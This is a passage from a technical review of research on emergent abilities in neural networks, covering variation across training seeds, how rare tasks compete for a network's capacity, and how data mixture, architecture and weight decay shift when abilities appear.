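A larger network was not always more likely to succeed. On the counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as width increased, although the successful runs kept getting better. For example, suppose that at three increasing widths the chance of success is 60%, 30% and 80%, and successful runs average 80%, 85% and 90% accuracy. If failed runs score 5%, the overall means are 50%, 29% and 73%. Someone who saw only the means might mistake the medium-sized networks' lower success rate for worse counting in the runs that succeeded.

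In an earlier workshop paper, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) proposed that depth changes the chance of success, whereas width improves the runs that succeed. The counting results don't fit this division, because width changed the chance of success too.

### The smallest size that works and the size where most runs work

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two thresholds that can't be told apart with only one run at each model size. The first, which they call the minimum capacity, is the size at which some runs begin to succeed. On addition, it was three layers when they varied depth and two heads per layer when they varied width. The second is the larger size at which success becomes the most common result.

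At the first threshold, highly successful runs appeared abruptly while the rest still failed, without scores first drifting upwards in all the runs. This is some of the best evidence that a sudden change with model size can be real, because it comes from whole distributions of results.

This is still a threshold for what networks learned in training, and it doesn't prove what smaller networks can represent. If one run in a hundred would succeed at some size, 200 runs would all fail about 13% of the time. The networks also trained for at most 30,000 steps, so smaller ones might have succeeded with longer training. The exact minimum of three layers is uncertain too, because an appendix lists two-layer networks among those with the clearest clusters on addition.

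The minimum is not a fixed number of parameters either. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, where d is its width, and each head here adds 64 to the width. The three-layer network with eight heads and the six-layer network with two heads are both at the minimum for addition, but by this estimate the first has about 9.4 million parameters and the second about 1.2 million.

### Why the clusters are not just a product of scoring

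These results use exact match, so the scoring objection applies to them too, since small differences in ability between networks might produce large differences in score. Zhao and colleagues checked this with a continuous measure. For each test example, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged these losses over all the examples.

The worst token matters because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, and average loss would hide it. If 39 tokens have a loss of 0.01 each and one has a loss of 5, the average is only about 0.13, even though the network gives the correct token at that position a probability of less than 1%.

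The measure has no cutoff. It changes continuously with the probability the network gives each token, even when a different token becomes the worst, because the two tokens' losses are equal at that moment. On addition, the runs still formed two clusters, with few in between. If exact match had only exaggerated small differences between the runs, their worst losses should have been similar, so the failed networks were evidently far from the right answer on at least one token.

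A single continuous measure could still produce apparent clusters by stretching some differences and compressing others. But the clusters also appeared when the researchers used the lowest probability given to any correct token, which spaces the same results quite differently. The evidence is weaker for counting, where the failed runs' losses were more spread out.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

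A third task makes it easier to guess what separates the clusters. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn English statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. Every question in the training data fitted both the rule of moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and the actual English rule of moving the main clause's auxiliary.

The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The correct rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simpler one moves "doesn't" and produces an ungrammatical question. Models score close to 100% on such sentences if they follow the correct rule and close to zero if they follow the simpler one. Both kinds of model do almost perfectly on sentences like those in the training data.

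Here too, the results were bimodal across seeds, and some seeds produced smooth scaling curves while others produced jumps. The two rules predict scores at opposite ends of the scale, so the models in one cluster probably learned a different procedure from those in the other. The weak version of the new-algorithm hypothesis requires such a difference, although the evidence for it comes from the models' answers, not their circuits.

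### Relearning MMLU

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from two trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained each whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from the MMLU training set. The main experiments used 80 random reinitialisations per mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the larger model's mixtures.

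| Parameters | Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | MMLU accuracy across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Above 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | Around 25% or more in every run |

Using either more MMLU questions or a larger model eliminated the failing cluster. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice.

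The clusters for the smaller model at 10% also remained when the researchers measured loss. They applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. If the true distribution had only one peak, a departure this large would occur less than once in a thousand trials.

A model near 0% does far worse than the 25% expected from guessing, so it must usually be failing to name a valid option. The gap between the clusters is therefore mainly between models that learned to give a valid answer and models that didn't. Some runs in the upper cluster scored above 25%, which means they had also recovered some knowledge.

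The MMLU jumps that Wei and colleagues collected started at the level of guessing, not near zero. So although the Qwen experiments show that learning an answer format can depend on chance, they provide much less evidence about why larger models became better at choosing the right answer.

Reinitialising the top of a trained model is also only a rough stand-in for training a new one. The lower layers keep what they learned in the original training, and the smaller model could already score 39.5% on MMLU before the intervention. The experiment tests whether a model regains an ability, and every run shares the same random start below the top layers. Zhao and colleagues call for repeating the work with models trained entirely from scratch.

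### Stable averages and unstable abilities

In the largest set of full language-model training runs, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, which seems at first to contradict the findings above. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training.

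The outlier test could not have detected runs that split into two groups of similar size. It flagged a run if its score was more than two standard deviations from the average for models of that size. If five runs score 5 and five score 90, every run is about one standard deviation from the average, so the test flags none of them. The narrow spread of scores is better evidence of stability. But on several harder tests every model scored no better than guessing, so there were no successful runs to compare with failed ones.

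The individual answers were much less stable than the scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers, and found that it settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test with equally popular options, two models with that kappa would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions, even if their total scores were the same.

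Scores on a broad benchmark can stay steady across seeds even when particular abilities appear with some seeds and not others, because the benchmark, like average loss, averages over many successes and failures. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, for example, some small Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated string.

Larger models' average scores also vary little between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three-billion-parameter models trained from three seeds. On the grammar test BLiMP, however, the same three models differed by 1.6 points, and the training method being tested made performance slightly worse with one seed and better with another. These differences are small, and three seeds would often miss an ability that only one run in five learns.

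Researchers who want to estimate this variation with less compute often reuse most of a single run. *Metadata Conditioning* checked a 1.6-billion-parameter model by repeating only the last tenth of training, with three different sets of data. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats retraining large models with new seeds as requiring too much compute, and instead measures how much scores vary among the last few checkpoints of one run. Both methods can show how noisy a score is. But if the model learned an ability early in the run, every version will probably have it, and the researcher won't see how often a fresh run would fail to learn it.

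Large gaps between seeds are easier to find in narrower tasks. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes many fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on 2,000 examples from HaluEval-QA, a collection of questions with true and made-up answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required standard, and several were close to guessing, so almost no run scored near the average. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports a similar split when small models learn from a larger one, though with only three to six seeds per condition.

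*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) is closer to the addition experiments. It trained networks on reversed addition at lengths of up to 16 and on related tasks, such as addition without carrying, at lengths of up to 32. Although all five seeds used the same data, only some produced networks that could do reversed addition at the longer lengths. Accuracy at those lengths also fluctuated widely during training, so whether a run counted as a success could depend on when training stopped.

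A seed can also make a whole training run go badly. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight language models reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Unlike bimodal results on a single ability, these failures are easy to see in the overall loss.

Chance may matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. After an early period of disagreement, the larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones did not. If the same is true of particular abilities, single runs are least reliable for small models, which is where researchers look for the start of a sudden gain.

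### What a single-run jump says about the minimum size

A jump in a published curve sets only an upper limit on the smallest model size that can learn the ability, because a single failed run at a smaller size is weak evidence that the size is too small. If a smaller model had a 10% chance of learning the ability, a researcher would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

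The addition and counting experiments support part of the new-algorithm hypothesis, since those tasks had a real minimum network size for learning to generalise. But that minimum can be well below the size at which a single-run curve jumps, and between the two sizes a larger network only makes success more likely. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* therefore warns, in its summary for general readers published with the 2026 ICML conference programme, against trusting one model to show what a given size can do.

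## How the training data decides which abilities need a large model

Repeated training runs show that a larger network often has a better chance of learning an ability. Part of the reason seems to be that tasks in the training data compete for the network's capacity. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that common tasks take up most of a small network's capacity and keep overwriting what it learns about rare ones. If so, the size at which an ability appears depends on how often the training data requires it.

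### Whether more data would let a small model catch up

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, so a small model that lacks an ability may just need more training. Huang and colleagues first argue that this can't be the whole explanation. They use a common formula for how loss depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

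E is the loss that neither more parameters nor more data can remove. As D grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but the loss of a model of fixed size N stays above E + A/N^α. If a larger model gets below that limit with a finite amount of data, the smaller one cannot match it with any amount of data.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper on Chinchilla, fitted this formula to the results of its training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives the fitted values as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. With those values, the formula makes these predictions:

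| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 2.21 |
| 1 billion | Unlimited | 2.05 |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 2.01 |

If developers divide a larger model's computation optimally between parameters and data, its data term is α/β ≈ 1.19 times its parameter term, so its loss above E is 2.19·A/N^α. This falls below the smaller model's limit once the larger model has about ten times as many parameters, because 2.19^(1/α) is about 10.

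The conclusion depends on extrapolating the formula to an amount of data nobody can test. Huang and colleagues accept that the power law may not hold there, and offer the argument only as motivation for their experiments. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* presents it as something scaling laws show, which is too strong. The fitted values are also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* re-estimated them and found significant changes in E and β, but not in A and α, which determine the small model's gap above E. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which parameters and data interact. On one collection of training runs, its error when extrapolating to more data was less than half that of the standard formula. A more accurate formula could put the small model's limit somewhere else.

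Even if the extrapolation is right, it predicts only the average loss that trained models reach. It doesn't show what the smaller model fails to learn, or rule out that different weights would give that model a lower loss.

### Which features a narrow network keeps

To find out what a small model would miss, Huang and colleagues built a simplified network that learns many tasks at once. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task depends on its own block of them. The network compresses the input into a few values shared by all the tasks, then calculates each task's answer from those values. The network's width is the number of shared values.

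A feature here is a direction in the input that matters for one task. Its strength, λ, is the loss on that task from ignoring it. If the task makes up a share π of the examples, keeping the feature lowers the average loss by:

u = π·λ

Huang and colleagues call u the feature's utility. They prove that the best network of width w keeps the w features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

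Suppose there are two tasks, one making up 95% of the examples and the other 5%. Each has features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. The table shows which feature the network gains with each increase in width.

| Width | Feature gained | Utility | Average loss | Loss on the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.950 | 0.69 | 1.64 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.238 | 0.46 | 1.64 |
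| 3 | Common task, third | 0.106 | 0.35 | 1.64 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.059 | 0.29 | 1.64 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.050 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.038 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.05 × 1, which ranks fifth, so the network learns nothing about the task until its width reaches 5. At that width, the loss on the rare task drops by about 60%, while the average loss falls by about as much as it does at neighbouring widths. The network doesn't learn the rare task's second feature until width 10. A network trained only on the rare task would learn the first feature at width 1.

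This ranking resembles the quantization model's list of quanta, but it depends on strength as well as frequency. A complex task spreads its strength over many weak features, so a network needs more width to learn it than to learn a simpler task of the same frequency. When Huang and colleagues varied complexity, the network learned some features of a rarer task before the weaker features of a more common one.

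In the main experiment, networks of different widths learned 32 tasks, and the loss on each task closely matched the prediction. With enough width, a network could learn a task that made up only 0.25% of the examples. The narrow networks did not catch up when training lasted for a million steps instead of 100,000. A network's loss on tasks that ranked too low for its width stayed near the loss of a network that had learned nothing about them.

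This is firmer evidence than the scaling formula, because here the theory gives the lowest loss that any network of a given width can reach. But these networks only calculate weighted sums, so gaining a feature is much simpler than gaining an algorithm.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking describes what a network has learned by the end of training, but not how a wide network learns from examples it rarely sees. Huang and colleagues argue that common tasks change the weights only while the network still makes errors on them. A narrow network never has room for all the features of the common tasks, so updates from those tasks keep changing its weights. A wide network masters the common tasks, and their updates then become smaller and interfere less with other learning.

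They illustrate this interference with one unit and two tasks. Let θ be the small angle by which the unit has turned from the common task's direction towards the rare one's. An update on the rare task increases θ, and each update on the common task multiplies it by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, about 82% of the angle remains after ten common updates but only 13% after 100, so if the rare task reappears then, the unit has to start almost from the beginning. With two units, each can specialize in one task.

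A network keeps a rare feature only if its utility is higher than that of the common feature that could take its place. In the worked example, a network of width 4 might briefly learn the rare task's first feature, which has a utility of 0.050, but further training would replace it with a common feature that has a utility of 0.059. At width 5, the competing common feature has a utility of only 0.038, so the rare feature stays.

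To test forgetting directly, the researchers changed the gap between rare examples while keeping their overall frequency the same. They withheld the rare task for 64 to 1,280 steps, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. At the longest gap, about 400 of the batch's 512 examples came from the rare task. With longer gaps, every network had learned less by the end, but the drop was much steeper in narrow networks. Their knowledge of the task rose after each such batch and fell almost to nothing before the next, while wider networks kept more of it and built on it.

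Putting the examples into fewer batches also means that fewer updates contain them. The researchers limited the size of each update, so some of the harm from long gaps may come from having fewer updates rather than from forgetting. But that doesn't explain why, between batches, narrow networks lost what they had just learned.

Interference can also cause forgetting in a network with spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a transformer with two million parameters on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition, one after another. It lost each earlier task when trained on the next. When they mixed in model-generated examples of the earlier tasks, it kept all four. The network evidently had enough capacity for all of them, and had forgotten the earlier ones because the later training data didn't require them.

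In another experiment, Marek and colleagues found that a model with six million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty for changing its earlier predictions. After training on 20 tokens per parameter, it could improve at Spanish without losing English.

### Adding two artificial tasks to a language model's training

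Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OLMo, a family of openly documented language models. They trained models of five sizes, from four million to four billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models differed mainly in width, since the smallest had eight layers and the others had 16.

They inserted short examples of two tasks into this text. For each task, they picked 100 unrelated tokens and assigned each one a number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens were followed by a third that indicated whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the addition task, the third token was the one whose number equalled the sum of the first two modulo 100. The models never saw the numbers and had to infer them from the examples. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs in each task were reserved for testing.

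These examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. At one per batch, a full run of about 50,000 batches included each training pair about ten times.

Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks, and they correctly answered pairs they had never seen. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often enough showed grokking, which is delayed success on new examples. The spacing of the examples also mattered. When the researchers inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, the models learned the task less well.

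**Internal features.** In models that had learned the comparison task, one direction in the first layer's output encoded the hidden order of the 100 tokens. When Huang and colleagues replaced the value along this direction with one from another prompt, the model's answer changed as expected 96% of the time. For addition, they counted the waves of different frequencies that make up the rotation algorithm. Larger models and those trained on more frequent examples developed these features faster, and models that had the features tended to do well on the unseen pairs.

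**Gradient conflict.** The researchers also looked at the weights most important for the comparison task, and compared the direction of change that would improve the task with the direction that came from ordinary text in the batch. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged almost exactly 0 in the one-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09.

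On average, ordinary text pushed the smaller model's weights slightly in the helpful direction, which is not evidence of erasure. The large swings from batch to batch are better evidence, because they would drown out the weak signal from the rare task. Geometry explains some of this, since a narrow network has fewer weights per unit and unrelated changes overlap more by chance.

These experiments also qualify Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes get similar test scores at the same loss. When the comparison task appeared ten or more times per batch, task loss fell with general loss along roughly the same curve for models of every size. When it appeared once per batch, larger models had lower task loss at the same general loss, while the smaller models' task loss levelled off, one size after another. A shared loss threshold may therefore hold for abilities that are needed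 often in the training data, but not for rare ones.

### A solution the small model could hold

The comparison results count against the strong version of the new-algorithm hypothesis. Smaller models followed the same course as larger ones when examples were common, so a limit on what they can represent probably doesn't explain their failure when examples were rare. The addition results are less informative, because only larger models succeeded even when examples were common. But the network that Nanda and colleagues decoded could add modulo 113 with a single layer, so a small OLMo model could probably represent the solution.

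The results fit the weak version. The models that succeeded contained features that the others lacked or had only partly formed, and those features belong to recognisable procedures. The others might have failed even with a perfect optimiser, because in the simplified network, the setting with the lowest average loss leaves out the rare task. As in the quantization model, the limit is how much a small network can hold at once. Fine-tuning changes which abilities reduce the loss most, which also explains why it can give a small model an ability that its original training did not.

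Huang and colleagues say their explanation complements those based on what a network can represent and how efficiently it uses data. They tested no model larger than four billion parameters, and their inserted tasks are far simpler than most of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list. A complex ability may also depend on skills that the model gains from other text, so the frequency of direct examples might not reliably predict when the ability appears.

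### Making a task more common instead of making the model larger

If frequency times strength determines which features a network keeps, a more common task should need a smaller network. In the example with two tasks, the width at which the network first keeps a feature of the rare task depends on that task's share of the data as follows.

| Rare task's share of examples | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
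| Width needed | 32 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Raising the task's share of the training data from 1% to 25% reduces the width needed by a factor of five. The Qwen experiments on relearning MMLU showed a similar trade-off.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured the tradeoff between model size and how often facts appear in the training data. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters. With the mixture fixed, models below a certain size remembered almost nothing about these people, while models above that size showed a rapid rise in accuracy to over 60%. The threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the text.

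Models of a single size also showed a threshold in the share of biographies in the training text. A model with 70 million parameters memorized almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, but improved steadily once their share passed 30%. At a share of 20%, training for 16 times as long left accuracy near zero, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times. The sudden changes remained when Gu and colleagues measured loss, so exact scoring did not cause them.

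A sudden gain with model size therefore need not involve a new algorithm, because recalling an invented person's birthday only requires storing a fact. Similar thresholds appeared for calculating the slope between two points, which does require a procedure. The same competition for capacity can evidently delay both memorizing facts and learning procedures.

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by comparing a network to someone packing a bag of limited size. The network should use its capacity wherever the next unit lowers the average loss most. For web text, that benefit shrinks as the model grows, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns. The biographies become worth learning only when the benefit from web text falls below theirs. If loss on web text falls as M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, the minimum frequency at which it learns a fact should be:

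f ∝ M^(−(α+1))

In the experiments, α was about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but the measured exponent was 1.152. At the measured exponent, a model half the size needs to see a fact about 2.2 times as often, and a model a tenth of the size about 14 times as often.

Increasing the share of one kind of data leaves less room for everything else. When biographies made up 30% of the training data for a 410-million-parameter model, its average performance on general tests fell by about two percentage points, and it still learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. Gu and colleagues got better results by removing biographies. Keeping only a quarter of them and repeating each more often raised accuracy to 23.5%, with general performance within the limits they had set. Keeping 56.25% raised accuracy to 39.8%, but when they kept 62.5%, each biography appeared too rarely and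 accuracy fell almost to zero.

Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more common in the training data may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model. That seems plausible for a few chosen skills, but a developer can't raise the share of every rare skill at once. The developer also has to know which skill is missing and have suitable examples of it, whereas a larger model can learn rare skills that nobody thought to include.

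### Repetition and the pattern of the examples

The arrangement of examples can matter as well as their frequency. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which a network has to attend to one or a few relevant tokens. At first, the network spreads its attention evenly, so in a sequence of 512 tokens the relevant one gets 1/512 of the total. As with the two layers of the copying circuit, attending to the token and using it correctly each help little without the other, so both improve slowly before the loss drops suddenly.

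For a simplified version of the task, the researchers derived how long the network stays on the plateau before this drop. With T tokens in a sequence, d numbers representing each token, and B copies of the relevant token, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to:

T·√d / B

Showing the relevant token four times in each sequence thus shortens the plateau to about a quarter of its length. Repeating content across sequences also helps. If one particular token fills the relevant position in a share p of the sequences, the plateau shortens by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about 1.8 for d = 64 and p = 0.2. The network first learns what to do with the repeated token, which trains it to attend to the right position, and it then learns the other tokens faster.

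Zucchet and colleagues found similar effects in transformers on a lookup task that requires an induction head. The network saw a list of pairs and had to give the partner of one item. Repetition within the list sped up learning by a factor of up to four, and repetition across lists by a factor of up to two, even when the test lists contained no repeats. Too much repetition led the network to choose whichever partner appeared most often, which works on repetitive training data but not in general.

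These experiments concern abrupt learning in networks of a fixed size. They are relevant to jumps with scale only if small models fail because training ends before they leave the plateau. In that case, more repetition could make an ability appear in smaller models. Zucchet and colleagues say it is unclear whether the published jumps in large models come from longer training, greater capacity or both.

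An earlier paper, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), showed that the data can also determine whether a network learns to use examples in its prompt. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters followed by one to classify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or copy the label of a matching character in the sequence. The researchers then tested the networks on new characters. In each test sequence, they randomly assigned two of the familiar labels to these characters, so only copying would work.

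The networks learned to copy when the training data contained many different characters and the same character often appeared several times in one sequence. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 helped, even though each one became rarer, because rarity made memorising the labels less useful. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' results, since only the individual characters were rare and copying remained useful in most sequences.

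The networks learned to copy but did not memorise when every character was equally common. They did both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural language. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the same data and with the same number of parameters and layers. None of these did better than chance on the new characters.

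## How architecture and optimiser move the point of the jump

The number of parameters alone doesn't determine where a jump occurs, because a change of architecture can decide whether an ability appears, as it did for Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks. Changing the optimiser can have a similar effect.

### Two tasks that depend on attention

To test designs under controlled conditions, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern.

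In the linear-map task, the network reads a row of random bits and writes a second row of the same length. Each output bit is the parity (odd or even) of a few input bits, as in Barak and colleagues' task. Each output has its own set of input bits, which stays the same throughout a training run. In the standard version, rows have 16 bits and each output depends on three input bits.

A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task in sudden steps. The average loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped when the network learned another output bit. At one of these drops, two heads switched together from nearly even attention to the pattern for that bit. Networks with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

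In the cellular-automaton task, the network sees successive states of a row of coloured cells. A table gives each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With four colours, the table has 64 entries. The main experiments used 256 possible tables, and the network had to work out from the earlier states which one applied. The attention pattern is simpler here because every cell depends on the same three relative positions in the previous state.

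### How input length and sparsity affect learning

With rows of eight bits, the networks learned every version of the linear-map task. With 16 bits, they struggled when about half the bits were relevant. With 32 bits, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32.

The number of possible patterns may explain part of this. There are 70 ways to choose four bits out of eight, 12,870 to choose eight out of 16, and about 601 million to choose 16 out of 32. When the output depends on every bit, the network just has to spread its attention evenly, which an untrained network already roughly does. But there are only 496 ways to choose two bits out of 32, fewer than the 560 ways to choose three out of 16, so the length of the row seems to matter in itself.

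In the cellular-automaton task, longer rows also meant a longer plateau before the network made any progress, although the rule for each cell was no more complicated. With 512 cells per row and 16 states, or 8,192 tokens, the network had made no progress after 10,000 steps. The numbers of tables and colours mostly had no effect on the length of the plateau.

As a control, Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to every head's attention scores at the correct positions. The plateau in the cellular-automaton task then lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the row length. In the linear-map task with eight relevant bits out of 16, the network finished learning in under 1,000 steps with the bonus, whereas it had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it.

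The network's size and training data were the same with and without the bonus, so finding the attention pattern must have been the main obstacle. The control shows that the rest of the task was easy to learn. It doesn't prove that the network's own weights could have produced the pattern, since the researchers supplied it from outside.

### More heads or larger heads

Adding heads of a fixed size lowered the final loss on both tasks, but it also added parameters. A more informative comparison kept the number of parameters constant by splitting a total width of 128 evenly among 1 to 128 heads. A head's dimension is the number of values it uses to compare tokens and carry information, so it ranged from 128 with one head to 1 with 128 heads.

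Both tasks favoured many small heads, but the cellular-automaton task also required a minimum head dimension. The network with 128 tiny heads learned the linear-map task quickly, but it learned the cellular-automaton task much more slowly than networks with fewer, larger heads. Baherwani and colleagues think this is because a head needs enough dimensions to carry information about which table applies.

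They suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so having more heads makes it more likely that one will find it. If each head independently had a 5% chance of finding the pattern in a given time, the chance that at least one would find it is 34% with eight heads and 99.9% with 128. The real heads are not fully independent, since two of them learned one output's pattern together. The experiments also do not test the search explanation directly.

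### When extra layers help

Extra layers made the linear-map task harder to learn. One-layer networks solved it reliably, but networks of the same width with eight or 12 layers had not solved it after 10,000 steps. The deeper networks, which had many more parameters, could also represent the solution, because a transformer layer can pass its input on unchanged.

On the cellular-automaton task, extra layers helped only when there were several possible tables, in which case a single layer was not enough. When the network had to choose among 64 tables and apply the chosen one four times per step, performance improved steadily as layers were added. This task requires several operations in sequence, and the proofs about depth suggest that extra layers should help with such tasks.

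A developer who scaled up by adding layers would therefore see one of these abilities improve and the other disappear. The developer could not tell from either result how many parameters the corresponding ability needs.

### Replacing attention

MLP-Mixer replaces the transformer's attention, which weights positions differently for each input, with learned weights that combine positions the same way for every input. This suits the linear-map task, whose relevant positions never change during a run, and MLP-Mixer learned it about ten times as fast as the transformer. With 32 bits per row and three relevant bits per output, MLP-Mixer was the only design tested that made any progress.

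MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer on the cellular-automaton task, probably because it has to learn the same three-cell pattern separately at every position. Baherwani and colleagues also tried five designs that process a sequence through a running memory, including Mamba and RWKV, and all five did worse than the transformer on both tasks.

These results show that the best design depends on the task, but they may not carry over to language, where the relevant positions in a sentence depend on its words. Baherwani and colleagues accept that patterns that depend on the words, such as the ones induction heads use, may behave differently.

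### Sudden learning from depth alone

Depth can also make learning more abrupt without changing what a network can represent. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) studied networks whose layers only calculate weighted sums. Two such layers in a row still calculate a weighted sum, so the second layer adds no new functions.

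They treat the training data as a set of patterns that link inputs to outputs with different strengths. Let λ be the strength of a pattern in the data and π₀ the network's small starting value for it. With the units of time and the scale of the inputs set to 1, the network's value for the pattern after time t is:

one layer: π(t) = λ·(1 − e^(−t)) + π₀·e^(−t)

two layers: π(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/π₀ − 1)·e^(−2λt))

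The table gives the time needed to learn two patterns when π₀ is 0.001.

| Network | Strength of pattern | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| One layer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Two layers | 1 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Two layers | 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 8.4 |

The one-layer network starts learning both patterns immediately and at the same rate. The two-layer network follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as the model by Nam and colleagues, and learns the strong pattern before the weak one. Someone who saw only the two-layer curves might think the network gained a new ability at each rise, although a single layer can hold both patterns.

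Jarvis and colleagues mainly studied what happens when each network trains briefly on the outputs of the one before. Deep networks can then keep the strong patterns and drop the weak ones, while one-layer networks gradually lose everything. Their mathematics covers only weighted sums, not attention or other kinds of computation, so it shows that depth can cause abrupt learning but not that depth causes the jumps in language models.

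### Learning rate, weight decay and starting weights

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models, weight decay also shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate multiplied by the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, the weights shrink by 0.1% per step and would halve in about 700 steps if nothing else changed them.

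Liu and colleagues used the overall size of the weights to explain grokking in 2022. A network with large weights can fit its training examples in many ways, most of which fail on new examples. Solutions that generalise tend to have weights near some smaller size, w_c. If the network starts at a larger size, w₀, it quickly fits the training data, and the remaining error is then too small to change the weights much. Weight decay slowly shrinks them, so the time to generalise is roughly:

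t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Here γ is the strength of the decay. Doubling γ halves the delay, and a network whose starting weights are small enough has no delay.

Liu and colleagues varied the starting weights and weight decay of a small network that learned to imitate another network. When its starting weights were twice the usual size, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a decay of 0.03, and generalised quickly with a decay of 1. With starting weights half the usual size, it generalised quickly in every case. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the delay before it generalised was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude. Holding the weights at 0.8 times their usual starting size almost removed the delay.

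Too much weight decay prevents learning altogether. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a model with 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10. The share of runs that generalised was 20% with no decay, 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1. The network's size was fixed throughout, yet on a scaling plot the rise from 20% to 90% would look like the effect of a larger network.

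A failure can also mean only that training stopped too soon. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the overall size of a network's weights at different multiples of the size at which it normally generalised. It still generalised at sizes above the normal one, but the delay grew exponentially:

T ∝ e^(7.5·ρ)

Here ρ is the chosen multiple. Making the weights 10% larger therefore roughly doubles the delay. A network that would normally succeed after 6,000 steps would then need about 12,700, and a researcher who stopped at 10,000 would record a failure.

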